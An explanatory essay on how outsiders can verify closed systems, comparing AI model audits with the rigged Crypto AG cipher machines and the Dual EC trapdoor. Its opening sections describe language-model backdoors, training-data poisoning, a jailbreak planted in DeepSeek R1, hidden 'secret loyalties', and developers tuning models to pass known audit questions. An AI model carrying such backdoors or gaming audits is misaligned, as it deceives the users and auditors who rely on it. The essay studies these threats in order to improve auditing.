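# How Outsiders Verify the Security of Closed AI Systems

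## What outsiders can see of a closed system, and what a clean test proves

A system is closed if the people who rely on it cannot inspect its design, code or internal data. Examples include the proprietary cipher machines that governments bought in the twentieth century and many of the leading AI models of 2026, which run on company servers and reach their users over the internet. Anyone who depends on such a system has to judge its security from outside, with whatever access the maker allows.

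Suppose a foreign ministry buys a cipher machine to protect its cables, and the maker keeps the scrambling method secret. The ministry's staff can type in any message and study the scrambled text that comes out. But if the method has a flaw that lets someone else read the cables, the scrambled text may look the same as it would without the flaw.

A hospital that pays an AI company to summarise patient notes sees only the notes it sends and the summaries it gets back. The model runs on a computer that the hospital has no direct access to. It is a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text by repeatedly calculating which fragment is likely to come next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that an automatic process called training adjusts until the model predicts a very large collection of text well. The hospital's software reaches the model through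 an API (application programming interface), a channel that accepts requests in a fixed format and returns answers. The company that runs this service is the operator, which may or may not have developed the model. The hospital interacts only with what Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, call the system, meaning the trained network (the model) plus the filters, data connections and interface around it.

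Both customers can ask whether the system is the one the seller promised, whether it has a hidden weakness, and whether the operator handles it and the data passing through it as claimed. The answers are independent. An operator could serve the advertised model without knowing that somebody had tampered with its training. It could also serve a sound model but keep copies of every patient note after promising to delete them, and the customer could not detect those copies by querying the model.

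The ministry is better placed than the hospital to tell whether it got the promised system. If it keeps the device under guard, the one it tested in March is the one it uses in June. The hospital's operator can change the model, or the software around it, overnight. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of AI companies, warns that such changes can make an accurate audit finding misleading within days or weeks.

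### Who could plant a weakness

A hidden weakness is an exploitable flaw that the user does not know about. Many are accidents, but a backdoor is a weakness that somebody plants on purpose and that only the holder of a secret can use. In an AI model, the secret is usually a trigger, an input that causes behaviour the model does not otherwise show.

The vendor can tamper with a closed AI system most easily, since it designs the product. If a separate company hosts the model, that company can alter the weights or add instructions to each request before the model receives it. An employee of either company might do the same without the employer's knowledge. A state can pay or order any of these people to tamper with the system, or steal their passwords and do it itself.

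An outsider can also compromise an AI model by poisoning its training data, a threat with no close counterpart in cryptography. Developers gather much of that data from the public internet, so the poisoner doesn't have to break into anything. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report on tampering with advanced models, rank data poisoning as the main route of attack. They describe how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories that ended up in the training data of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, and so gave users a way past its safety restrictions. They also cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models of between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Within that range, the number of documents needed did not grow with the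 size of the model. Banerjee and Aarne take the result to suggest that a small number of documents could poison a model of any size, but that is an extrapolation, because the largest commercial models are much larger than those tested.

Some planted flaws don't need a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne use "sabotage" for tampering that makes a model perform worse, which ordinary performance tests should detect fairly easily. A secret loyalty is harder to detect. It is a covert disposition to advance the interests of a particular person or organisation across many situations. Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models of the time lacked the situational awareness and agency for a sophisticated secret loyalty, but might acquire both in the near future.

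Planted and accidental flaws call for different kinds of search. Ordinary use has some chance of exposing an accidental flaw because nobody chose where it would lie, and whoever finds it can exploit it. Someone who plants a backdoor can choose a trigger that testers are unlikely to try. In a scenario that Banerjee and Aarne sketch, a coding model inserts security holes only when the code looks American and contains a company name or government term that the developer's own tests would not include. The holes resemble ordinary programming mistakes and appear at a rate normal for AI-written code, so an outsider who found one would have no proof that anyone had planted it.

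### Four kinds of access

How much of this an outsider can investigate depends on what the operator lets them touch. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four kinds of access. Brundage and colleagues provide a much finer list of 37 entries, only seven of which give direct access to the system. Most of the others are documents, logs, interviews and meetings. Placed under the four headings, some of the main entries look like this:

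| Access | What the outsider gets | Examples | Methods it allows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs, nothing more | Queries to the deployed model through its API | Test sets, hand-written attacks |
| Grey-box | The same, plus some internals | Output probabilities, hidden reasoning text | Attacks guided by those probabilities |
| White-box | The weights and everything computed from them | Activations (the intermediate values behind an answer), gradients, further training of the model | Directed searches for bad inputs, study of the model's inner workings |
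| Outside-the-box | What surrounds the model | Training data, source code, evaluation records, board minutes, staff interviews | Tracing a fault to the data or to a decision, designing better tests |

Researchers draw the boundaries between levels of access differently. Brundage and colleagues and Hurel and colleagues include training data in white-box access, while Casper and colleagues exclude it. The narrower definition is more useful for hidden weaknesses, because an assessor can have all of a poisoned model's weights without ever seeing the documents that poisoned it. Hurel and colleagues, whose project Google supported, also point out that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to giving external evaluators "sufficient access", but that there is no agreement on what this means.

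The merit of black-box access is that querying a system produces evidence of what it does, while documents only describe it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues on this ground that auditors should never accept less. This argument depends on the operator giving auditors the same model it gives customers. Casper and colleagues also worry that a developer who knows the test questions can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. A black-box tester cannot separate the model from its filters, so a refusal to do something dangerous might come from either. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, compare black-box testing to doing biology without a microscope.

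### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers found a way around much of a similar problem long ago. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs listed requirements for military ciphers, including that the system should not depend on secrecy and should cause no trouble if the enemy captured it. The modern form of Kerckhoffs's principle is that a cipher should stay secure when everything about it except the key is public. The mathematician Claude Shannon later put this more bluntly as "the enemy knows the system being used."

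Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, concede that hiding a design can make an attacker's work harder, but they object to relying on it. Secrecy gives designers who count on it a false sense of safety, and over time closed designs tend to be weaker because fewer people have looked for mistakes. Independent experts can examine a published cipher, so a buyer does not have to trust the seller's word about the method. But Hall and colleagues also cite the security writer Bruce Schneier's warning that open code helps only if people study it and developers fix the problems those reviewers find.

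The principle works because a cipher can be separated into a large design, which can be public, and a small key, which its users can replace in minutes. A language model is harder to divide this way because its weights determine its behaviour, and replacing them means training again. The weights are also the valuable part of the product, so a company that published them would be giving away what it sells.

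Hosting also makes secrecy easier to keep. *Gaming security by obscurity* (2011) starts from the question of why people can hide a key but not a program, when both are strings of bits. A hidden key only has to stay secret, but a hidden program also has to run. A buyer can take apart a cipher machine on their own desk, whereas a hosted model runs on the operator's hardware and outsiders see only its answers. Those answers may still reveal something about the model. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) treats recovering weights from queries as a form of codebreaking in which the analyst chooses the messages, and notes that developers design neural networks to be accurate, not to resist such an attack.

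Even full publication would give a model's users less assurance than it gives a cipher's users, because experts can read a cipher's specification line by line but can't read a model's weights that way. Banerjee and Aarne observe that poisoned data leaves no obvious fingerprint in the weights of the kind that security tools can flag in altered code.

### The arithmetic of a clean test

An outsider can test a closed AI system without access to its design or weights, but a clean result can mislead. Customers of the Swiss firm Crypto AG tested its rigged cipher machines and kept buying them. A simple probability calculation shows how misleading a clean result can be.

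Suppose the hospital draws n requests at random from its usual traffic, sends them to the model and finds nothing wrong with any answer. Let p be the true share of such requests on which the model fails. If the draws are independent, the chance of n clean answers in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a run that clean would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

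Statisticians call this the rule of three. Drug-safety specialists use it for side effects that no patient in a trial suffered. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to their methods, stresses that a drug may still cause a reaction that did not appear in its trial. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) gives the general form for any confidence level as −log(α)/n, where α is the accepted chance of error.

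With 3,000 clean queries, the hospital can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%. For 99% confidence, it would need about 4,600. This is useful for judging everyday reliability, but a service that handles a million requests a day could stay within the 0.1% bound and still fail a thousand times a day.

The tester has to fix n in advance. Someone who restarts the count after every failure will eventually get 3,000 clean answers in a row from a model that fails far more often than 0.1% of the time. *Bellman Language Models* (2026), which applies the rule to conversations with AI agents, notes that the 95% figure becomes approximate when the tester checks after every conversation. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound that holds no matter when the developer decides to stop. It limits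 the chance that the next session will produce a kind of failure not yet seen. The tester must also be able to recognise a failure, because a subtle security hole that a reviewer misses is counted as a clean answer.

The most important condition on the 3/n bound is that real inputs must be drawn in the same way as the test inputs. If the hospital tests with cardiology notes and then opens a children's ward, it has to start counting tests again from zero. Li and colleagues can correct for a difference between test inputs and real ones, but only when the tester knows what the difference is.

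A backdoor breaks this condition by design. Suppose the trigger is a particular string of twelve digits, and the tester sends random twelve-digit strings. Each query has one chance in 10^12 of hitting the trigger, so the chance that any of 3,000 queries hits it is about three in a billion. The test will almost certainly come back clean whether or not the backdoor exists. If the tester initially thought there was a 10% chance of a backdoor, a clean result should lower that estimate by less than a millionth of a percentage point.

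The bound is correct, since a failure rate of one in 10^12 is below 0.1%. But it is the wrong quantity, because someone who knows the trigger sends that string instead of random ones, and for them the failure rate can be close to 100%.

More random testing would not solve the problem. Pushing the bound down to one in 10^12 would take three trillion clean queries, or about 95 years at a thousand a second, and whoever planted the backdoor could offset all that testing by adding a few digits to the trigger. A search that does not rely on luck can help. Casper and colleagues argue that white-box methods find rare failures more reliably than queries alone, and Tlaie and Farrell list the analysis of gradients, which measure how sensitive an output is to small changes in the input or the weights, as one way to look for backdoors. These searches offer no guarantee like the 3/n bound, and theorists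 have proved that no efficient test can detect some backdoors in neural networks.

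## Crypto AG: rigged cipher machines that customers tested and kept buying

During the Cold War, more than 120 countries bought cipher machines from Crypto AG, a company near the Swiss town of Zug, to keep their cables secret. From 1970 the American Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and West Germany's intelligence service, the Bundesnachrichtendienst (BND), secretly owned the company and rigged the machines so that they could read most customers' messages.

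Several customers noticed that something was wrong, complained, got a repaired version and kept buying. Proof that the weaknesses were deliberate came only in February 2020, when American, German and Swiss journalists reported on two leaked internal histories: a 96-page CIA account from 2004 and an oral history that German intelligence officials compiled in 2008. *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020) told the story in the Washington Post. *Operation RUBICON*, by the founders of Crypto Museum, a Dutch online museum of cipher machines, gives a more technical account. The founders had advised the journalists.

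### Two owners and two versions

Boris Hagelin, the Swedish engineer who founded Crypto AG, helped American codebreakers long before he sold them the company. In 1951 he agreed to sell his best machines only to countries that the US government approved, and from 1960 the CIA paid him under a written contract. When electronics began to replace gears in the mid-1960s, his staff had almost no experience with them. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes for the United States, designed the cipher for the company's first electronic machine, the H-460. The Americans, who until then had mostly kept good machines away from certain countries, could now supply those countries with machines that had weak ciphers.

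Hagelin sold the company on 4 June 1970 for 25 million Swiss francs (about $7 million according to Crypto Museum, about $5.75 million according to Miller). The BND took the shares and passed half to the CIA eight days later. The share certificates named no owner, and the BND hid behind a chain of intermediaries. The Liechtenstein law firm that handled the paperwork thought a German trust company was the owner, and the trust company thought it was acting for the German federal property office, which was a cover for the BND. The engineering group Siemens sent Crypto AG technical advisers, through whom the German cipher service could influence designs. Siemens was also ready to pose as the owner if anyone asked. Miller reports that only one member of Crypto AG's new board knew about the CIA.

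The company sold its machines in two versions, which the NSA called "readable" and "unreadable". Crypto Museum's *Hagelin HC-520* describes a portable machine from 1977 whose unreadable version was meant for NATO countries, Switzerland and Sweden, while nearly everyone else got the readable one. Over time the NSA moved more NATO members onto the readable list, including Italy, Spain, Greece and Turkey, although the BND objected to spying on allies. Dobson (2020), in *Operation Rubicon*, counts only Germany, Sweden and Switzerland as safe. A test of one HC-520 therefore proved little about another. A Swiss officer could have examined his own, found it sound and recommended the model in good faith to an Argentine colleague whose machine was rigged.

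### How a weak cipher can look random

An electronic cipher machine of this type expands a short key into a long stream of bits, called the keystream, and combines it with the message. Usually, two equal bits give 0 and two different bits give 1. If the message is 1011 and the keystream is 0110, the machine sends 1101. The receiver uses the same key to produce the same keystream, then combines it with 1101 to get 1011 back.

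The rule also works for an eavesdropper who already knows part of a message. Combining 1101 with the known text 1011 gives 0110, which is the keystream. In a known-plaintext attack, an analyst recovers a stretch of keystream this way and tries to work out from it how the machine will encipher everything else. Spies can often guess part of the original text, because official messages tend to open with the same formal phrases. A customer testing a machine can type in a message and look at the result.

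With a sound cipher, recovering part of the keystream doesn't help an analyst predict the rest. Teaching slides from the University of Texas at Austin give the standard requirement, called the next-bit test. No matter how many bits of the stream an analyst has seen, their chance of predicting the next one in any feasible amount of computing time should stay very close to one half.

A shift register, the basic component of these machines, fails this test badly when used alone. A 16-bit register is a row of 16 cells, each holding a 0 or a 1. At every step the row moves one place to the left, the leftmost bit drops out as output, and the machine fills the empty cell on the right with a sum of bits from fixed positions. If the designer chooses those positions well, the register produces 65,535 bits before it repeats, with an almost perfect balance of 32,768 ones and 32,767 zeros. But the first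 16 bits of output are the original contents of the 16 cells, and an analyst who has those bits and knows the wiring can calculate all the others.

Designers therefore combined several registers and added steps that hid this regularity. The H-460 used registers of this kind, and according to Crypto Museum, codebreakers knew a successful attack on such ciphers before two researchers published it in 1989. In the 1960s, NSA analyst Peter Jenks had realised that a skilled mathematician could design a circuit whose output looked endlessly random but repeated often enough for the NSA's computers to find the pattern. Some years later, according to the German history, the CIA and BND required rigged algorithms to be "undetectable by usual statistical tests". They also required that anyone who found the flaw be able to mistake it for a human or implementation error.

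Almost all the rigged machines had a deliberate weakness but no hidden key or secret switch. (One exception was a voice encryptor, the CSE-280, which concealed the key in the signal at the start of each transmission.) The NSA still had to intercept the messages and process them on powerful computers, though Miller reports that the rigging sometimes cut the work from months to seconds. The weakness was not quite a backdoor in the strict sense, because no secret key prevented others who worked out the flaw from using it. The Dutch Navy, for example, learned to read messages encrypted by Crypto AG machines.

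### Complaints and repairs

By 1976 Italy and Egypt had both discovered that the H-460's cipher was weak, and they wanted an explanation. Heinz Wagner, the new chief executive, had come from Siemens and knew who owned the company. He took the machines back and had a different new algorithm installed for each customer. The new algorithms were stronger, but the NSA could still break them with more computing power. Because their algorithms now differed, Italy and Egypt could no longer pool what they learned about a common cipher.

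Egypt complained again in 1978, this time about the T-450, a similar machine for teleprinters. The NSA designed a replacement that was harder to break but whose messages it could still read. Meanwhile Jürg Spörndli, a Crypto AG engineer who didn't know about the CIA's involvement, had written his own changes that would have made the T-450 completely secure. After an argument inside the company, the Egyptians got the NSA's version.

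Peter Frutiger, the head of research and development, had already given some customers real repairs. In 1974 he corrected the MCC-314, a machine for encrypting many channels at once, after Austria and Yugoslavia found a weakness that the German cipher service had built into it. Syria then discovered that its CSE-280 voice encryptors were weak, and Frutiger gave the Syrians a secure algorithm. The NSA noticed because it could no longer read Syrian traffic. Wagner fired Frutiger in March 1977, to the dismay of the NSA and the CIA, which would rather have kept him on the payroll so that he stayed quiet.

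After the disclosure in 2020, Frutiger gave the newspaper *NZZ am Sonntag* a different account of his departure. He said that he had known about the operation and cooperated with the CIA and NSA, and that he left by choice because he no longer wanted to help rig machines. Miller describes him as an engineer who had long suspected a link to German intelligence, and the CIA history says that he "had figured out the Minerva secret" (Minerva was the code name for Crypto AG). Minutes from 1975 show that Frutiger attended a meeting with NSA and CIA staff at the American electronics company Motorola. Crypto Museum takes this as support for his claim to have known. The minutes are suggestive, but the Americans were posing as consultants from a private firm, and the minutes don't show whether he resigned or Wagner fired him in 1977.

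In 1978 Wagner hired Mengia Caflisch, an electrical engineer who had worked in radio astronomy. NSA officials warned that she was "too bright to remain unwitting". She soon began looking for faults in the company's products and designed an algorithm for a data encryptor, the HC-740, that the NSA feared it couldn't read. The factory had built 50 HC-740s with her algorithm before management intervened. The company sold them to banks, which the agencies were not trying to spy on, and put the rigged algorithm into the rest.

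The most serious discovery concerned the HC-500 series, Crypto AG's leading product, which had sold more than 1,700 machines. In February 1979 Spörndli found that he could break the cipher with about 100 characters of known plaintext. Crypto Museum credits him alone, but he told Miller that he and Caflisch had run the tests together. They studied the machine's internal operations and how each step depended on the others, so they had far more information than a customer who could only compare messages.

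In principle, 100 known characters are enough to identify a ten-letter key (the length the HC-520 used) for any cipher, because a wrong key would almost never reproduce all of them. But there are about 141 trillion such keys, and trying them all at a million a second would take more than four years. The HC-500 was weak because its structure allowed a shortcut. Crypto Museum calls Spörndli's attack theoretical, but it alarmed Crypto AG's owners because the NSA had expected the algorithm to last at least 20 years.

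The NSA quickly designed a repair. For the HC-520, a technician had to solder in three new memory chips in place of the old ones. In June 1979 the Argentine Navy found the same weakness and summoned Wagner to Buenos Aires. Wagner was afraid that the Argentines might throw him out of an aircraft, as the military regime did with its opponents, and offered them the new chips at once. The CIA suspected that Frutiger had told the Argentines about the weakness, but never proved it.

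The Argentines accepted, but they also wanted to know how to attack their neighbours' machines, and they asked Crypto AG not to tell those neighbours about the flaw. A customer that found a weakness had a reason to keep quiet, because it could use the weakness against others as long as they didn't know about it. This made customers less likely to warn one another and realise how often the same thing was happening.

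### A repair that passes the customer's test

After several such scares, the agencies wanted a mathematician inside the company who could design better-hidden weaknesses and answer customers' questions. Swedish intelligence put forward Kjell-Ove Widman, a mathematics professor. In 1979, a BND officer told him at a Munich hotel who really owned Crypto AG, and he agreed to help. He became the company's scientific adviser and met the NSA and the German cipher service every six weeks to work on new algorithms.

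In 1981 Widman redesigned the HC-500 cipher. The new version withstood advanced known-plaintext attacks, including the kind the Argentines had used, yet the NSA and the Germans could read it as easily as before. The key also grew from 10 letters to 20, which raised the number of possible keys from about 1.4 × 10^14 to 2 × 10^28. The longer key would defeat someone who tried every possibility, but it gave no protection against an agency that knew how to read the cipher without doing so.

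The customer had reported a particular attack, and Crypto AG, knowing the customer would repeat it on the new machine, designed the new cipher to resist it. When the attack failed, the customer could easily have concluded that the repair was thorough, although the test didn't show whether the cipher had other weaknesses. An AI developer who knows what an auditor will ask can likewise design a system to pass.

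The agencies also learned from each complaint which weakness customers could find, and they hid it better in the next version. In the cases above, customers got a secure repair only when an engineer made one without the owners' approval. When the NSA designed the repair, the agencies could still read the customers' messages.

A skilled customer could have looked inside the machine instead of testing its output. The HC-520's cipher was a program stored on three chips. Opening the case erased the keys and any saved message, but not the program. In *NSA's Backdoor of the PX1000-Cr*, Marsiske analysed a different device this way. It was a pocket messaging machine that Philips sold with an NSA-supplied algorithm from 1984. He started from a published copy of its memory, rewrote the cipher in a modern programming language and checked the result against a simulation of the device.

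The new cipher's 64-bit key was longer than the 56-bit key of the public cipher it replaced, but Marsiske found suspicious restrictions in how the machine used the key. Four bytes could each start with only 16 of the 256 possible values. He had software and published mathematics that a navy in 1979 lacked. Other researchers have used reverse engineering too, on the secret radio ciphers of the TETRA standard.

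### Argentina after the Falklands War

In 1982 Argentina fought Britain for ten weeks over the Falkland Islands and lost. Afterwards the Argentines became convinced that the British had been reading their messages, and they summoned Widman to Buenos Aires. They had good reason to suspect their HC-500 machines, but there was another possible explanation. Their forces had also used two older devices, one from Crypto AG and one from its competitor Datotek, which scrambled speech by analogue methods and were easy to break.

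Widman blamed the speech scramblers, telling the Argentines that the NSA had probably broken those but that the HC-500 machines were unbreakable. "The bluff worked," according to the CIA history, and Argentina kept buying from Crypto AG.

It worked because the Argentines couldn't tell where the leak came from. The enemy could just as easily have learned their secrets through a weak scrambler, a rigged cipher machine, a careless operator or a spy. To identify the source, the Argentines would have needed to know which messages the British had read and which device had carried each one, and the visitor who offered them an explanation worked for the people who had rigged the machines.

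Outsiders still disagree about who helped Britain get intelligence from Argentina's encrypted messages. Miller, following the CIA history, reports that the Reagan administration passed Britain intelligence from Argentina's Crypto AG machines. Crypto Museum says that the NSA refused to help, and that the Dutch Navy showed British codebreakers how to break both the Datotek and the Crypto AG systems. Both accounts might be partly true, since the US could have passed on selected intelligence while refusing to teach Britain how to break the ciphers.

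### What the agencies say they read

The CIA history gives figures for the NSA's success around 1980, which Crypto Museum reproduces:

| Machines | Share of intercepted traffic that the NSA could read |
| --- | --- |
| Electronic machines that the Americans and Germans had influenced | 96% |
| Older mechanical Hagelin machines | 82% |
| The CX-52, an improved mechanical machine | 50% |
| New machines from Gretag, a Swiss competitor that refused to cooperate | 7% |

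The gap between 96% and 7% is the best available measure of the rigging's effect, although it isn't a controlled comparison. Gretag's customers were different governments with different habits, and its machines may have differed in quality for other reasons. The 82% for the older machines shows that many customers' messages were easy to read without any rigged electronics. By these figures, replacing an old Hagelin machine with a new electronic one made a customer's messages slightly easier to read, even though it looked like an improvement in security.

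All the percentages come from the agencies that ran the operation, and no outsider has checked them. They cover only intercepted traffic, so they exclude messages the NSA never picked up. Miller also warns that the histories are biased towards presenting the operation as a triumph. Still, American and German officials did not dispute that the documents were genuine, and the number of countries that independently found weaknesses makes the general account credible.

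### Suspicion without proof

The Soviet Union and China never bought from Crypto AG because, Miller says, they suspected its ties to the West. They didn't need to find a flaw in a machine to decide against buying it. They could also do without its machines, since they already had cipher systems that the Americans found almost impossible to break.

Leaving Crypto AG did not guarantee a smaller country secure machines. Egypt eventually turned to Mils Electronic in Austria, which Western intelligence also controlled, although Crypto Museum is unsure how far this affected its products. Turkey wanted Aroflex, a secure machine that Philips and Siemens had built for NATO. It turned down a civilian model, probably because it thought the model was insecure. The NSA, the Dutch security service and Philips then gave Turkey a modified version of that model that looked like a real Aroflex. Gretag's machines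 were secure, but Crypto AG and its owners spread damaging stories about them.

Clues had been accumulating in public since the 1970s. William Friedman, the American codebreaker who had made the first agreement with Hagelin, left his papers to a library in Virginia, including letters between the two men. In 1986 President Reagan announced that the United States had precise evidence of Libya's role in the bombing of a Berlin nightclub, and described messages between Tripoli and the Libyan embassy in East Berlin. Iran knew that Libya used Crypto AG machines. Iranian officials questioned Hans Bühler, the company's salesman in Tehran, but kept buying from him.

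Iran arrested Bühler in March 1992, held him for about nine months and released him on $1 million bail, which the BND secretly paid. Miller presents the arrest as Iran finally acting on its suspicions about the machines. But Crypto Museum says the charges never mentioned rigged equipment, and that the CIA later concluded Iran had probably seized him to trade for an Iranian held in Switzerland. Bühler had known nothing about the agencies' involvement. He came home traumatised, began to ask what he had been selling, and told the press that German and American intelligence had backdoors in the machines. He also contacted Frutiger, who had secretly filed a complaint with the authorities.

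The Swiss federal police questioned board members and examined machines but found no evidence of rigging. In principle, they had much better access than any customer because they could compel people to answer, but most board members didn't know who owned the company. Examining machines also had limits, because the same model could contain either a secure cipher or a readable one, and even a proven weakness could have been an honest mistake.

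The *Baltimore Sun* came closer in December 1995, when it reported that the minutes of the Motorola meeting named an NSA cryptographer, Nora Mackebee. Crypto AG's chief executive blamed disgruntled employees and called the rest "pure invention". In 1996, *Der Spiegel* reported that a former employee had confirmed that Mackebee insisted on certain algorithms. In 1998, the magazine *CovertAction Quarterly* was right about the company's links to intelligence but claimed that the machines transmitted their secret keys along with the messages. Only the CSE-280 did, so a customer who checked any other model for this would have found nothing and might have felt reassured.

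At least half a dozen countries cancelled or suspended contracts after the Bühler affair, including Argentina, Italy, Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Indonesia. Iran was not among them and resumed buying almost immediately. The publicity did more damage to the partnership between the company's owners, the BND and the CIA. The BND feared exposure and sold its half to the CIA, which became sole owner in 1994.

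Crypto AG kept selling partly because its denials were plausible and partly because replacing a country's cipher equipment is expensive and disruptive. Former officials told Miller that many governments, especially in poorer countries, never got around to replacing theirs. By the mid-1990s the company was surviving on American money, and good encryption was becoming available as ordinary software. Its owners sold the business in 2018, and a successor company continued the foreign sales. When the histories became public in February 2020, more than a dozen countries were still using the machines, and Switzerland suspended the successor's export licence.

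The leaked documents showed who owned the company, how the agencies had chosen the algorithms, and that the weaknesses were intentional, none of which the customers' tests could prove. To prevent such a discovery, a CIA officer had gone through founder Hagelin's files in Zug in 1982, with his permission, and removed the incriminating papers. The public has still seen only excerpts of the two histories because the source who provided them didn't allow the journalists to publish them in full.

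In November 2020 a Swiss parliamentary committee reported on a separate set of files that it had found in a Cold War bunker. The files showed that the Swiss government had known about the operation since at least 1993 and had used the intelligence it produced. Some Swiss officials therefore already knew that Crypto AG's machines were rigged when others examined them and reported finding no evidence of it.

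## Dual EC: a public standard with a secret key behind it

Crypto AG's customers could not read the ciphers they depended on, but anyone could read Dual EC, an algorithm for generating random numbers that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in full in a 2006 standard. A year later, two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever had chosen one of its constants might be able to predict its output. The NSA had supplied that constant, and documents leaked in 2013 suggested that the agency had planted the weakness. In 2015 the network equipment company Juniper announced that it had found unauthorised code in its firewalls, and researchers discovered that an intruder had replaced Juniper's version of the constant.

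### Why encryption needs unpredictable numbers

A computer setting up an encrypted connection must create a key that no eavesdropper can guess. It collects a little true randomness from unpredictable physical events in the machine, and a generator stretches this into as many random-looking numbers as the computer needs. The generator computes its output from an internal state, a number that it updates as it runs. Anyone who learns the state can calculate all later output, unless the computer mixes in fresh randomness.

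Some of these numbers become secret keys, but others are public. When two computers open a connection, each sends the other a nonce, a random number used only once, before encryption begins. As with a cipher machine's keystream, seeing some of the output must not help anyone predict the rest. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) calls this the most important design goal. If an eavesdropper can work out the generator's state from a nonce, they can calculate the secret key that the same computer generates a moment later. They can then decrypt the messages just as the intended recipient does, even if the cipher itself is perfect.

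### The algorithm and its trapdoor

Dual EC works with points on an elliptic curve. Each point is a pair of numbers (x, y) that satisfies a fixed equation, and a rule defines how to add two points to get a third. Adding s copies of a point Q together gives the point sQ. A computer can quickly calculate sQ from s and Q, but nobody knows a practical way to find s from Q and sQ on a curve of the size Dual EC uses. Finding s is called the discrete logarithm problem, and much of modern cryptography depends on its difficulty.

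The standard fixes two points, P and Q. If the current state is s, the generator calculates:

output = the x-coordinate of sQ, without its first 16 bits

next state = the x-coordinate of sP

On P-256, the standard's smallest curve, the state s has 256 bits and each output has 240. An eavesdropper who sees the output can't recover s from it.

But suppose the eavesdropper knows a number d for which P = dQ. They first restore the 16 missing bits by trying all 2^16 = 65,536 possibilities. About half of these are not the x-coordinate of any point on the curve, which leaves some 32,000 candidates. One of them is sQ (or its mirror image, which works equally well). Multiplying this point by d gives:

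d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

The x-coordinate of sP is the generator's next state, so the eavesdropper doesn't need to find s. The eavesdropper can identify the right candidate by comparing each one's predictions with a little more of the generator's output.

Small numbers show the same trick. Replace multiples of a point with powers of a number, and keep only the remainder after division by 23. Let Q = 5 and d = 3. Then P = 5^3 = 125, which leaves a remainder of 10. If the state is s = 4, the output is 5^4 = 625, which leaves 4 (that it equals the state is a coincidence). The next state is 10^4 = 10,000, which leaves 18. Someone who sees only the output 4 and knows d can calculate 4^3 = 64, which also leaves 18. The method continues to work in later rounds:

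| State s | Output (5^s mod 23) | Next state (10^s mod 23) | Key holder's calculation (output^3 mod 23) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 4 | 18 | 18 |
| 18 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| 9 | 11 | 20 | 20 |

In the toy version, anyone can find d by trying the 22 possible powers of 5. The real curve has about 2^256 points, which is too many to try, so only someone who already has d can use it. A designer can easily get d by choosing a secret number first and using it to calculate Q from P.

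Unlike the flaws in Crypto AG's ciphers, the flaw in Dual EC is useless to anyone without the secret key, even a cryptographer who understands it perfectly. The NSA calls this kind of arrangement NOBUS, short for "nobody but us".

### What outsiders could show in 2007

Microsoft researchers Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson presented the attack in a short talk at a cryptography conference in August 2007. *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90 Dual Ec Prng* describes how they tested it by choosing their own secret number and putting a matching Q into the algorithm. In every experiment, 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the state.

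Shumow and Ferguson could not test the standard's own Q in this way. Every pair of such points on this curve has some d connecting them, so the existence of d proved nothing about anyone's intentions. A Q that an honest designer picked at random would look exactly like one that a dishonest designer calculated from a secret number. They therefore said that they did not know how the designer had chosen Q and were not accusing NIST of deliberately planting a backdoor.

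NIST kept the algorithm. After Bruce Schneier warned readers of *Wired* against Dual EC, NIST wrote to him that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers or ever would. This was a poor reason to keep Dual EC, because nobody outside the organisation that chose Q could have obtained such evidence by studying the algorithm.

Some people who worked on the standard had known more. In October 2004 John Kelsey, one of its two named authors, asked Don Johnson, a colleague on the drafting committee, where Q came from. Johnson replied that it was "(in essence) the public key for some random private key". That private key would open the backdoor. Johnson added that the NSA had rejected the idea of generating Q in another way and had forbidden him to discuss it publicly. Kelsey wrote in 2014 that he had not understood why Johnson's reply mattered. When Ferguson raised the problem with the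 committee in 2005, the NSA answered that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way".

A description of the trapdoor was also public a year before the talk. Two employees of Certicom, a Canadian cryptography company, had applied for a patent in January 2005 that covered both using the trapdoor and avoiding it. The application appeared online in July 2006, but according to Bernstein and colleagues it went largely unnoticed until December 2013.

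Outsiders had meanwhile found a different flaw that was detectable in the output. In 2006 Kristian Gjøsteen, and then Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko, showed that Dual EC's bits were slightly biased. The obvious remedy was to discard many more than 16 bits of each number, which would also have closed the backdoor by leaving an eavesdropper too many missing bits to guess. NIST published the standard without making the change.

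### The leaked documents and the withdrawal

On 5 September 2013, the New York Times, ProPublica and the Guardian reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. According to the Times, classified memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness the Microsoft researchers found. That December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the default generator in its BSAFE software library. The deal helped explain why dozens of commercial products included an algorithm that was thousands of times slower than its competitors and that experts had warned against.

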